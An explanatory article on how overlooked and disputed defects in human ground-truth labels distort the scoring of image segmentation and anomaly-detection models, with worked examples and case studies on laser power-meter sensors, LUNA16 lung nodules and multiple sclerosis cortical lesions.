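# Missed and Disputed Defects in Ground-Truth Labels: How They Distort the Evaluation of Segmentation Models

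## How a segmentation model is scored against human labels

Image segmentation sorts the pixels of an image into classes. In defect segmentation, one class is background and the others are defects, such as a scratch on a cast part, a crack in a bridge deck, or a lesion in a brain scan. Most segmentation models are neural networks that learn from images on which people have marked the defects. Engineers then test a model on other images marked by people and report how closely the model's marks agree with the human ones.

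Annotators draw or check these marks, and their marks on the test images make up the ground truth. The term overstates how reliable the marks are, because annotators overlook faint defects and disagree about whether some faint marks are defects at all. A model loses points for detecting a defect the annotators overlooked, but not for missing it as they did. *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model* (Lad and Mueller, 2023) reserves the word "truth" for the masks that a hypothetical perfect annotator would draw. *Panoptica* (2023), which describes a scoring tool, prefers the term "reference labels" because factual ground truth is often absent. Below, "ground truth" means the labels a model is scored against, whether or not they are correct.

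### From pixels to masks

A segmentation model computes a probability for each class at every pixel of an image. Lad and Mueller write p_ijk for the probability that the pixel in row i and column j belongs to class k. The model assigns each pixel to the class with the highest probability. With only two classes, it marks a pixel as defective when its probability of being defective exceeds one half, and the marked pixels form the predicted mask. Many medical scans are three-dimensional and consist of voxels instead of pixels, but the procedure is the same.

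A semantic segmentation model only assigns a class to each pixel, so two touching defects of the same class merge into one region. An instance segmentation model outlines each object separately, usually with a confidence score.

*A comparative study of deep learning for cortical lesion MRI segmentation* (Molchanova, Cagol and colleagues, 2026) used 656 brain scans from four medical centres, in which raters looked for the small lesions that multiple sclerosis leaves in the cortex. In Basel, two raters assessed the scans independently. In Lausanne, two raters searched independently and settled their differences in a consensus review, then a technician outlined the agreed lesions. At the US National Institutes of Health, two raters worked independently and then held a consensus review, as did three raters at Louvain. A label that combines several annotators' labels, whether by discussion, vote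 or a statistical model, is called a consensus label. Despite this care, the labels at every centre depended on MRI scans and the judgement of the people who read them.

Labelling conventions also affect the masks. The lesions that the four centres marked typically measured at least 3 mm at their longest, so a smaller one would tend to be left out of the ground truth even if it was clearly visible. For the strongest scanner at the National Institutes of Health, the raters also kept a separate category of "potential lesions", on which they could not reach a conclusion. Molchanova and colleagues excluded these from both training and evaluation.

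### Overlap at pixel level

Let P be the set of pixels in the predicted mask and G the set in the annotators' mask. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap divided by the area that the two cover together, and the Dice coefficient is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas:

IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

Dice = 2 |P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)

Suppose the annotators' mask has 100 pixels and the model's has 60, of which 40 lie inside the annotators' mask. Together the masks cover 120 pixels, so the IoU is 40/120, or 0.33. Dice is 2·40 / (100 + 60), or 0.50. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and Dice always equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so both rank predictions for a given ground-truth mask in the same order. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, warn that reporting both scores adds no information beyond reporting one.

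Because both scores count pixels, a large defect affects them more than a small one. If an image has one defect of 950 pixels and five of 10 pixels each, a model that outlines the large defect perfectly and misses the rest finds only one defect in six but has a Dice of 0.97. Real scans show the same pattern. *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models* (Basit, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) examines two scans on which a standard model reached a respectable Dice of about 0.78. The lesions the model missed were disproportionately the small ones, which may be the only lesions present early in the disease.

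### Counting defects

To count defects instead of pixels, an evaluator first has to split each mask into separate objects, usually by connected component analysis. This method starts from any marked pixel, adds every marked pixel that touches it, then every marked pixel that touches those, and continues until the region stops growing. The resulting region is one component. In three dimensions, a voxel has 26 neighbours if contact at an edge or corner counts, the convention Molchanova and colleagues use.

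The next step is to apply a rule for deciding whether a predicted component matches one in the ground truth. A prediction that matches is a hit, a prediction that matches nothing is a false alarm, and a ground-truth defect that no prediction matches is a miss. True negatives are left out because nobody can count the defects that a model correctly did not predict. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing scores agreed on by more than 70 experts, points out that this rules out accuracy and specificity, which both require that count.

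Matching rules vary widely between papers. Molchanova and colleagues accept a single shared voxel as a match. So does *Learning to Look Closer* (2025), a study of small brain lesions, but it pairs each prediction with at most one lesion. *UnionCE* (2026) requires an IoU above 0.1, Basit and colleagues require one above 0.35, and *ESICA* (2026) requires at least 0.5. The prediction in the example above, with an IoU of 0.33, is a hit under the first three rules. Under the other two, it produces two errors, a false alarm for the prediction and a miss for the defect underneath it.

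An IoU threshold of 0.5 has the advantage of ruling out competing matches. Any prediction with an IoU above 0.5 must cover more than half of the defect. Two predictions that don't overlap each other can't both do that, so no defect can have two matches, and by the same reasoning no prediction can match two defects. Großkopf, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Redefining Instance Matching*, explain that this guarantee disappears below 0.5, where the evaluator has to choose between competing matches. Basit and colleagues choose greedily. They sort all pairs whose IoU passes the threshold from highest to lowest, and accept a pair if neither member already has a partner. Looser schemes let several fragments jointly match one defect, or one prediction match several defects. Großkopf and colleagues consider strict pairing well suited to ground truth with little ambiguity and little noise, which limits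 its use for faint defects.

The any-overlap rule can be too lenient. Under Molchanova and colleagues' definitions, one large prediction that touches three lesions counts as a hit with no misses. A lenient rule still makes sense for small defects. If a model's mask for a 3-by-3-pixel defect has the right shape but is one pixel too far left, the IoU is 6/12, and a rule that requires more than 0.5 rejects it. Maier-Hein and colleagues therefore recommend a lower threshold for small structures. The exact threshold is a matter of judgement (Basit and colleagues chose 0.35 by tuning on synthetic images), and defect-level scores from papers that use different rules are not comparable.

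Once the counts are in, the scores follow:

Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Recall = hits / (hits + misses)

F1 = 2 · hits / (2 · hits + false alarms + misses)

Precision is the share of detections that match the ground truth. Recall, which medical papers often call sensitivity, is the share of ground-truth defects that the model detects. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is called the Dice score when it is computed over pixels instead of defects.

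All three depend on a cut-off, because most detectors attach a confidence score to each detection and somebody has to choose the score below which to discard detections. Average precision avoids committing to one cut-off. The evaluator lowers the cut-off step by step, computes precision and recall at each step, and averages precision along the resulting curve. The protocol of COCO, a widely used benchmark of everyday photographs, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) follows it. The formula is worth checking, because papers use similar names for different measures. A well-known cell segmentation challenge in 2018 introduced a "mean average precision" in which "precision" meant hits divided by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses, and Reinke and colleagues found that influential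 later papers had adopted it.

### Four faults in the labels

Each of these scores measures agreement with the human labels, whether or not those labels are correct. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) names four types of annotation error: drops, spawns, flips and shifts.

A drop is a real defect that the ground truth leaves out. If a model detects it, the detection counts as a false alarm and lowers precision, but missing it carries no penalty because recall covers only the defects that annotators marked. Dice and IoU change in proportion to the omitted area, so a few small drops barely affect them.

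A spawn, or invented defect, is a mask that annotators have drawn over sound material. A model that correctly leaves the spot blank gets a miss, which lowers its recall, while a model that repeats the annotators' mistake is wrongly credited with a hit.

Flips are errors of class, such as a pore that the annotator labelled as a crack. An evaluator who scores each class separately will count a model's correct prediction of a pore as two errors, a false alarm for pores and a miss for cracks. If the evaluator scores only whether a defect is present, a flip doesn't affect the score.

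A shift, where the label's boundary is in the wrong place, lowers the IoU and Dice of a model that drew the correct boundary. Precision and recall don't change as long as the predicted and labeled defects still overlap enough to pass the matching threshold. If the overlap falls below the threshold, precision and recall both drop. If any overlap counts as a match, a shift rarely changes either.

How common each fault is varies with the data. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had four benchmarks relabelled and found that missing objects were the most common fault in all of them when objects of all sizes were counted, while wrong classes mostly affected fewer than 1% of objects. Omissions also affect some models more than others, which distorts comparisons between them.

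### A worked example

Suppose a set of test images contains 100 real defects. The annotators label 80 of them, miss the other 20 and make no other mistakes. Model A finds 75 of the labeled defects and 15 of the missed ones, and also marks defects in 10 places where there are none. Model B finds 78 of the labeled defects and 2 of the missed ones, and marks defects in 5 places where there are none.

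| | A against the labels | A against the truth | B against the labels | B against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 75 | 90 | 78 | 80 |
| False alarms | 25 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Misses | 5 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Recall | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

By F1, model A is the better detector, at 0.90 to 0.86. Anyone who had only the labels would choose model B.

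A model's precision drops by the number of omitted defects it detects, divided by the number of marks it makes. This drop is larger for A (15 out of 100) than for B (2 out of 85) because A detects more of the omitted defects.

Measured recall, by contrast, is too high whenever a model finds a smaller share of the omitted defects than of the recorded ones, and the error grows with the gap. Measured recall counts only recorded defects, and is 0.94 for A and 0.98 for B. True recall also counts the omitted defects, which are 20% of the total here. A finds 75% of them, so its true recall is about 0.90 (0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.75). B finds only 10%, so its true recall is about 0.80 (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.10). Some gap is to be expected, since a defect faint enough for people to overlook is probably hard for a model to find too.

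Medical statisticians met this problem long ago, when they had to judge one diagnostic test by another that was itself unreliable. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* constructs an example in which the reference test detects only half of the true cases. If a new test detects 80% of true cases and the two tests err independently, its measured detection rate is also 80%. If their errors among the sick have a correlation of 0.4, the measured rate is 96%. The arithmetic is the same as for model B. The new test catches 96% of the cases the reference found and 64% of those the reference missed, but the evaluator can measure only the first of these rates.

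Bad labels can make a model look either better or worse than it is. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reports that errors in the reference data pushed F1 too low across most of the range of prevalence, but B's F1 in the example is too high by 0.08. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* states that the direction of the bias depends on whether the test and the reference tend to err on the same patients.

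A ranking is most at risk when the models differ in how far they share the annotators' blind spots. If they share them to the same degree, their scores shift together and the order has a good chance of surviving. The simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* support this. The measured difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests was badly off only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were uncorrelated. Models A and B were constructed to resemble that case. Reversals like theirs may not be common. Penquitt and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed largely stable in the four relabelled benchmarks.

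One reason a model can share its annotators' blind spots is that both work from the same image. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, accepts an expert's marks on an X-ray as an adequate standard for testing whether a model finds dark patches, but not for testing whether it detects the disease itself, because both the expert and the model can miss what the X-ray doesn't show.

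Missed defects also affect training. If annotators leave out defects at random, a network has no consistent pattern to learn from the gaps. If they regularly leave out the faint ones, it learns to treat faint marks as background. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, added both kinds of error to brain tumour masks and found that segmentation methods coped fairly well with the unbiased errors but were sensitive to the biased ones. Their experiment concerned training, but it also suggests a problem for testing. Teams often have the same people label the training and test images under the same guidelines, so a model that has learned those people's biases is scored against labels with the same biases. A team that improved its training labels but kept its old test labels could even see its model's score fall.

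### Oversights and disputes

The example assumes that somebody knows there are 100 real defects. That is fair when an omission is an oversight, meaning that the annotator, shown the mark again, agrees it should have had a mask. The assumption fails for disputed defects, which are marks that some competent annotators call defects and others do not, even after a second look.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) introduced a test for separating label errors from legitimate variation, though for text rather than images. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and gave their reasons. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed everyone's labels and reasons under blinded conditions. A label counted as an error only if none of the annotators who had given it still stood by it. Any other disagreement counted as legitimate variation.

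Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, fitted a statistical model to these data. They treat a label as a measurement with three sources of error:

label = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the truth about item j, β_j is the item's difficulty, ρ_i is annotator i's consistent tendency, and σ_ijt is temporary noise on occasion t, such as from fatigue or distraction. Where annotators hold different but stable views, a further term, δ_ij, adjusts μ_j to the truth as annotator i sees it. A typical oversight comes from an unlucky value of σ, and a dispute comes from β or δ.

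Chew and colleagues found that the odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on the rest, but the odds of annotators later rejecting their own label were 0.68 times as high. It seems that annotators who depart from the majority on an ambiguous item mostly do so deliberately. The nine-fold figure warrants some caution because Chew and colleagues derived their measure of ambiguity from the annotations themselves. They intend the framework for images as well, but it is not known whether people who annotate defect masks behave like people who annotate sentences.

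An evaluator can correct an oversight by showing experts a model's false alarms, asking again whether they are real defects, and adding the missing masks. In a dispute, no single mask would satisfy everyone. One option is a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each answer.

Suppose that experts disagree about whether the 20 unrecorded marks in the example are defects. If none of them counts as a defect, the labels are correct and model B scores higher than model A, 0.95 to 0.83. If all of them count, A scores higher, 0.90 to 0.86. Assuming that each model's detections are spread evenly over the 20 marks, A overtakes B when about 15 of them count as defects. A strict panel of experts would therefore pick B and a lenient panel would pick A, even though the images and predictions are the same.

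## Laser sensor inspection: faint defects on parts labelled good

A laser power meter checks the output of lasers used in medicine, welding and precision manufacturing. The beam strikes a coated disk, which absorbs the light and heats up. In high-power sensors made by Ophir, the temperature difference across the disk generates a voltage, which the meter converts into a power reading. Burns and scratches in the coating can make the reading wrong, so inspectors examine the coating by eye.

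Zheng, Fu and Chen (2025), in *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors*, trained a model to do this job. It flagged many sensors that inspectors had labelled good, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that most of these apparent false alarms were real defects the inspectors had missed. This case resembles the 100-defect example above, except that the true number of defects is unknown.

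### From good images to a defect region

Zheng and colleagues had 366 images of sensors, 270 labelled good and 96 bad. Because defective sensors are scarce and new kinds of damage can appear, the team trained a model on good images only and had it flag anything that looked different. Researchers call this approach unsupervised anomaly detection, but it still depends on human labels because someone has to certify the training images as good.

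The software first finds the circular sensor, crops the image and separates the coating from the metal ring around it. Flips, rotations and colour changes turned the 270 good images into 723. A generative network trained on good images then added synthetic ones, bringing the total to over 2,000.

The model, U-Flow, converts each part of the image into numerical features at three resolutions. It then passes them through a normalizing flow, a reversible network that learns to map the features of good coatings onto a standard bell curve. This makes it possible to compute how probable any feature is:

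log p(f) = log p(z) + log |det(∂F/∂f)|

Here f is the feature, F is the flow, z = F(f) is the transformed feature, and the last term corrects for how much F stretches or compresses the space around f. Features unlike those of good coatings get a low probability. The anomaly score is a weighted sum of the negative log-probabilities at the three resolutions. Computing it at every position gives a heat map of the coating.

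The software turns the heat map into defect regions by keeping the positions that score above a threshold, grouping them by connected component analysis, discarding tiny groups and drawing a box around each of the rest. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1. Calculating F1 requires defective images, and they say they used those only for evaluation, so they appear to have tuned the threshold on the same labels they tested against. If so, defective parts wrongly labelled "good" would push the threshold up, because each faint defect the model correctly flagged on them would count as a false alarm.

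### The scores and the failures

Zheng and colleagues report an F1 of 0.857 and an image-level AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.957. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pixel-level AUROC was 0.961. Computing it requires masks of the defects, and Zheng and colleagues do not say who drew them.

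The model flagged 90 of the 96 bad sensors. Most of the six it missed had very subtle heat damage or a defect near the sensor's edge, where the cropping can interfere. For the good sensors, the paper reports an accuracy of "89.3%" but a count of 210 out of 270, which is 77.8%. An accuracy of 89.3% would mean 241 correct, so the model raised either 60 false alarms or 29. With 90 hits and 6 misses, the reported F1 would instead require 24 false alarms, so it may come from a separate test run.

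According to the failure analysis, "most" of the false alarms were on images labelled good that contained faint but real defects. Zheng and colleagues give no count, but "most" means at least 15 out of 29, or 31 out of 60. The table shows how the scores change if those images, or all the flagged ones, are relabelled as defective.

| False alarms at first | Relabelled as defective | Precision | Recall | F1 |
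|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 29 | 15 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 29 | 29 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 60 | 31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Relabelling can only improve the model's scores here, because each image that changes label turns a false alarm into a hit. Zheng and colleagues do not report a second search of the images labelled good that the model passed. Any defects in those images would count as misses and lower recall. In the table's second row, two hidden defects among the 241 passed images would bring recall below its original value, and twelve (5% of those images) would reduce it to 0.85.

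These scores are for whole images, so an image counts as flagged wherever the mark is on it. Zheng and colleagues show bad sensors on which reflections or edge artefacts produced false marks. A model could get credit for such a sensor without finding the actual damage.

### Is the model more sensitive than the inspectors?

Zheng and colleagues infer that the model is more sensitive than manual inspection. The counts support this if their second look at the false alarms was right. The inspectors found 96 bad sensors. The model found 90 of those and at least 15 more, for a total of at least 105. Defects that both missed would lower both detection rates in the same proportion, so they could not change which rate is higher. The model would have found more bad sensors than the inspectors even if only seven of its false alarms were real defects.

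The second look is the weak point, because the paper does not say who judged the false alarms, how many people did so, or whether they knew which images the model had flagged. A person looking at a faint mark with a red frame around it is more likely to see a defect than an inspector looking at a bare sensor. Medical researchers guard against this with blinded re-readings that mix in control images. The paper also gives no sign that anyone re-examined the 96 "bad" labels, some of which could be wrong too.

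Even with perfect re-reading, the comparison between the model and the inspectors would be unfair. Any detector can find more defects by flagging more parts, and at least some of the model's alarms may have been wrong. The inspectors have no false alarms only because their own labels are the standard. A fair test would compare the two at the same false-alarm rate, against labels produced by neither.

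An earlier paper, *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), reported a similar pattern of errors but described it more cautiously. It introduced PatchCore, another model trained on good parts, and reviewed every image the model misclassified on MVTec AD, a benchmark of 15 types of product and material. There were 19 false alarms and 23 misses. The paper attributed most of the false alarms to good parts that vary a lot in appearance or to ambiguous labelling, meaning changes that could also have been labelled as anomalies. It did not claim that the annotators had overlooked anything.

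### Visible marks and rejectable defects

An inspector decides whether a mark is present and, if so, whether it breaches the acceptance limit. An inspector who sees a faint scratch but passes the sensor because the specification allows it has not missed a defect. Zheng and colleagues propose changing the inspection specification to include "such borderline defects", which would turn many of the false alarms into hits. If the specification has to change for these marks to count as defects, some of them were probably acceptable under the existing one. In those cases, the model was applying a stricter limit than the inspectors rather than detecting defects they had missed.

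A visible mark on a laser sensor doesn't always mean a faulty reading. Ophir's *What's a Laser Power Sensor Damage Threshold?* defines a sensor as damaged when its reading changes by more than 1%, so a tiny scratch that doesn't affect the reading isn't damage. Ophir notes elsewhere that the surface may be visibly discoloured while the reading stays within that limit. But discolouration can also be serious enough to require a repair. MKS's *Common Reasons for Thermal Sensor Damage or Out of Tolerance Conditions* describes overheating that leaves a large discoloured area, after which the absorber needs replacing because it no longer absorbs evenly.

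Zheng and colleagues do not publish the specification their inspectors used, so Ophir's limit may not apply to these sensors. But it suggests that the dispute could be settled by measuring the flagged sensors against a reference meter while moving the beam across the coating, which would give a standard independent of the photographs. Changing the specification without such a test would raise rejections from 96 to at least 111, whether or not the extra 15 sensors measure power correctly.

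*Defect Spectrum* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) built acceptance limits into its test. The team relabelled four industrial benchmarks, including MVTec AD, because the original annotators had missed some defects, outlined others coarsely and often merged different types into one class. This took 580 hours, even with a tool that proposes a mask when the annotator clicks on a defect. The resulting dataset has 3,518 images and 125 defect classes.

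To test whether the new labels helped, Yang and colleagues trained one model on the original labels and an identical one on the new labels. The classes had changed as well as the masks, so they could not compare the models by IoU. Instead, they used each model's masks to decide whether a part would pass under limits that experts had set for each product. A zipper passed if its teeth had no defect and any fabric defect covered fewer than 4,800 pixels. A pill could have colour stains under 300 pixels but no cracks.

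Recall rose from 85.33% with the original labels to 96.07% with the new ones. The false-positive rate, the share of acceptable parts that the model rejects, fell from 49.60% to 16.50%. These improvements show the effect of better *training* labels. Measuring how much faulty *test* labels distort a score would require keeping the model the same and changing only the test labels.

The finer classes, rather than the labelling of missed defects, could account for much of the fall in false positives, because a model that has learned only "defect" or "no defect" cannot apply one limit to stains and another to cracks. The paper also does not say which masks determined whether a part was truly acceptable. If the new masks did, the model trained on them had an advantage because it had learned their annotators' conventions.

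### Hidden defects in the training images

When a model trains only on good parts, it learns to treat any overlooked defect among them as normal. The laser study used its 270 good images for both training and testing, so overlooked defects could affect what the model learned as well as cause false alarms in testing. Zheng and colleagues split the images 80/20 and used five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the images in turn. A mislabelled sensor would normally be in the training set for four rounds and the test set for one. The generative network could also have copied faint marks into its synthetic images.

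*SoftPatch* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much such defects harm PatchCore, which stores features from small patches of the good images and scores each new patch by its distance from the nearest stored one. If a scratch gets into the store, a similar scratch on a test image will be close to it and receive a low score. Jiang and colleagues added defective images from the MVTec AD test set to the training set, at a noise ratio of 10%. When they left those images out of the test, PatchCore's AUROC was 0.984, only 0.008 below its score with clean training data. When they kept them in, it was 0.683.

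The gap is so wide because defects in MVTec AD vary widely. A stored defect matches itself perfectly but rarely resembles a new one. Jiang and colleagues warn that the danger returns when similar defects recur, and they often do on a production line. The laser sensors had eight recognisable types of defect, and two of them, dark blobs and dark scratches, looked much alike. If a type of faint mark was common among the "good" sensors, the model could have learned to treat it as normal, and only the rarer types would appear among the false alarms.

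Such contamination also occurs without anyone adding it. Jiang and colleagues inserted no defects into BTAD, another industrial benchmark, yet their noise-resistant version of PatchCore scored 0.934 on one product, compared with 0.871 for the original. When they checked the training images, they found small scratches in many of the supposedly good ones.

Newer models have the same weakness. Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection*, tested one of them, Dinomaly, on MVTec AD. Its image-level AUROC fell from 99.6% with clean training data to 95.2% when 10% of the training images were defective, and to 87.4% at 40%. Average precision for finding defective pixels fell more, from 68.2% to 58.2% at the 10% level. This was close to a worst case because the defects added to the training data were also in the test set. On the Real-IAD benchmark,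 10% contamination lowered Dinomaly's AUROC by only one point.

In both experiments the researchers knew which images were defective, so the damage showed up in the scores. A factory has no such check if the same inspectors label the training and test images.

One remedy is to use models to help find bad training labels. Safarov and colleagues rank the training images by how abnormal they look, so that a person can check the most suspicious first. Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, tried a related method at Los Alamos National Laboratory on photographs of reflective metal parts. They ran 19 models on the training images labelled good, removed those that at least six models flagged, and retrained on the rest.

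U-Flow, the type of model used in the laser study, improved from a macro F1 of 0.76 to 0.93 on parts with one colour profile but fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on parts with another. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for good and defective parts. The test sets had only 55 and 58 images, so a few decisions could change these scores a lot. Removing flagged images can also discard good parts that merely look unusual, and Szklarzewski and colleagues recommend reviewing the flagged images selectively instead of deleting them all.

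### Agreeing on a defect but not its boundary

Szklarzewski and colleagues, whose inspection software from Los Alamos includes the annotation tool AnnoMate, describe another kind of disagreement, in which experts agree that a defect is present, and where, but draw its boundary differently. They therefore report centroid distance, the distance between the centres of two masks, alongside IoU. Small differences in outline have little effect on centroid distance, but it doesn't account for size. A 10-by-10-pixel mask centred inside a 20-by-20 one has a centroid distance of zero and an IoU of only 0.25.

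Szklarzewski and colleagues did not measure how much experts' boundaries differ, and their metal parts did not yet have pixel masks. They did show that pixel-level scores can diverge, using a metal nut from MVTec AD. PatchCore's pixel AUROC on the nut was 0.989, but its mask had an IoU of only 0.67 with the ground truth. Most pixels are background that the model easily ranks below the defect, which keeps AUROC high even when the outline is poor. The laser model's pixel AUROC of 0.961 is therefore weak evidence of how well it traced the damage.

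*RipBench* (2026), a benchmark of rip currents in the sea, provides the missing measurement for a different subject. Two experts each redrew the outlines in 200 frames that the other had annotated, without seeing the original labels. Whether a current was present had already been settled, so only its outline was in question. The experts' masks reached an IoU of 0.5 in 97.5% of 600 pairs, but 0.75 in only 57.3%. Scratches on metal probably have sharper edges than currents in water, but for a target as blurred as a rip current, a benchmark that required an IoU of 0.75 would reject one expert's mask, when scored against the other's, about 43% of the time.

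## Lung nodules and brain lesions: experts re-read the model's false alarms

Medical researchers have documented their re-readings in more detail than Zheng and colleagues did for the laser sensors. The organisers of a 2016 challenge on lung scans had experts re-examine a detection system's false alarms. Molchanova and colleagues did the same in their study of brain lesions, and also mixed in control marks to test the reviewers.

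### Three radiologists out of four

A lung nodule is a small, rounded spot that can be an early sign of cancer. *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (Setio, Traverso and colleagues, 2016) describes LUNA16, a public challenge launched that year to compare programs that look for nodules on computed tomography (CT) scans. The programs reported a position and a confidence score for each suspected nodule instead of a mask, but their results depended on human labels just as a segmentation model's results do.

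The 888 scans came from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection in which four experienced radiologists had read each scan. Each radiologist first sorted the findings alone into nodules of at least 3 mm, smaller nodules, and other abnormalities. Each then saw the other three's anonymized marks and could revise their own. They didn't have to reach a consensus. At least one radiologist marked a nodule of at least 3 mm in 2,290 places, but all four did so in only 777.

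Setio and colleagues put a nodule in the ground truth if at least three of the four radiologists had marked it, which left 1,186. They treated the other findings as what evaluators call ignore regions, rather than as healthy tissue. A program's score did not change if it marked one of the 1,104 nodules that fewer than three radiologists had marked, or any of the smaller nodules and other abnormalities. Setio and colleagues reasoned that these findings could matter for a different diagnosis, and that leaving them out eased the dispute over what counts as a nodule. As a result, no program got credit for finding the 416 nodules that exactly two radiologists had marked.

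Under this rule, a program's mark counted as a false alarm only if it was somewhere that none of the four radiologists had marked anything, or if it narrowly missed a marked finding. Apart from the near misses, any real nodule among the false alarms was therefore one that all four had left unmarked.

### Choosing which false alarms to re-read

Setio and colleagues took the false alarms from a system that averaged the outputs of several neural networks. They set its cut-off to allow one false alarm for every four scans, which gave 222 in total. Research scientists then removed obvious errors, such as blood vessels and ribs, and marks close to a finding the radiologists had already recorded. That left 127 possible nodules. For some of these, Setio and colleagues reused radiologists' verdicts from an earlier study. Four expert readers independently judged the rest.

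| Agreement required | Nodules in the original labels | False alarms accepted on re-reading | Share of the 127 | Share of all 222 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 4 | 2,290 | 108 | 85% | 49% |
| At least 2 of 4 | 1,602 | 91 | 72% | 41% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 1,186 | 69 | 54% | 31% |
| All 4 | 777 | 41 | 32% | 18% |

The same readings therefore support a claim that 85% of the re-read marks were real nodules and a claim that 32% were. The challenge's own rule gives 54%. The size of the panel also matters, because with a fifth reader the number of marks accepted by at least one person could only rise, and the number accepted by everyone could only fall. The figures in the last column are lower because they include the 95 marks that the scientists had screened out, and assume that none was an overlooked nodule.

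Under the three-of-four rule, the re-reading adds 69 nodules to the ground truth, an increase of about 6%. The combined system's false alarms fall from 0.25 per scan to 0.17. If the evaluator also ignores the marks that only one or two readers accepted, and the six that the readers called smaller nodules, the rate falls to 0.12, about half the original. Recall would rise only slightly, from 90% to 90.5%, for a system that had found 90% of the original 1,186 nodules and all 69 new ones.

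Most of the overlooked nodules were small or faint. Others were in scans with several nodules, or inside a larger abnormality. They were not especially controversial once pointed out. Of the 108 marks that at least one reader accepted, 64% got three or more votes, compared with 52% of the nodules in the original labels. But the software's cut-off and the scientists' screening had already removed weak candidates, which would raise agreement.

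Setio and colleagues mention no control marks. If the readers saw only spots the computer had flagged as suspicious, we can't tell how readily they would have accepted any plausible spot as a nodule.

### Testing on an unfamiliar hospital

Multiple sclerosis (MS) leaves lesions in the brain's white matter and in its outer layer, the cortex. White-matter lesions also occur in many other diseases. Cortical lesions are much more specific to MS, and doctors have used them in diagnosing it since 2017, but they are small and show up poorly on standard scans.

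Molchanova and colleagues wanted a model that marks only cortical lesions. They trained nnU-Net, a segmentation framework that configures itself to fit a dataset, with an objective adapted to small lesions. Of the 656 scans, they used most of those from Basel, Lausanne and the US National Institutes of Health for training and kept 85 back for testing. They also held out all 224 scans from Louvain, which came from a different make of scanner. The Louvain scans covered 72 people with MS or suspected MS and 40 with diseases that resemble it, each scanned in two ways.

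F1 was 0.64 on the scans held back from the three training centres and 0.50 at Louvain. The re-reading used MP2RAGE, one of the two scan types. On these scans, the model's average precision for the MS patients at Louvain was 0.58 and its average recall was 0.40. Under the study's one-voxel matching rule, every false alarm was in a place where the ground truth had no cortical lesion.

Two reviewers examined these false alarms. One was a neuroscientist with three years' experience of MS imaging, the other a neurologist with five. They received:

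- 109 false alarms from the MS patients
- 50 hits and 50 misses of similar size, drawn from the ground-truth masks
- 18 false alarms from the patients with other diseases

Molchanova and colleagues say the 109 are all the false alarms in this group, although their published average of 1.7 per patient would give about 122.

The reviewers saw each mark outlined on the scan and chose its class from a list that included several kinds of MS lesion, vascular lesions and blood vessels. They also rated their confidence on a five-point scale, gave reasons for any doubt, and said whether the outline needed correcting. They could not consult other types of scan.

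### Real lesions in the wrong class

One reviewer called 95.4% of the 109 false alarms MS lesions, and the other called 88.1% MS lesions. They disagreed mostly about where the lesions were. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Reviewer's verdict on the false alarm | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cortical MS lesion | 29 (26.6%) | 54 (49.5%) |
| White-matter MS lesion | 67 (61.5%) | 24 (22.0%) |
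| MS lesion, unclear whether cortical | 8 (7.3%) | 18 (16.5%) |
| Something else, or undecided | 5 (4.6%) | 13 (11.9%) |

Only the cortical lesions were wrongly left out of this ground truth. The annotators had set out to record cortical lesions, so they were right to omit white-matter lesions. When the model marks a white-matter lesion as cortical, it has found real damage but misclassified it. This error could matter to a patient, because a cortical lesion is stronger evidence for MS. If Molchanova and colleagues had asked only whether each mark was a lesion, the reviewers would have accepted nearly all of the marks as correct.

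Cortical and white matter lesions are hard to tell apart where white matter meets cortex. A leukocortical lesion extends from the white matter into the cortex and counts as cortical, while a juxtacortical lesion touches the cortex without entering it and counts as white matter. On a scan with 1 mm voxels, these lesions can differ by only a voxel or two.

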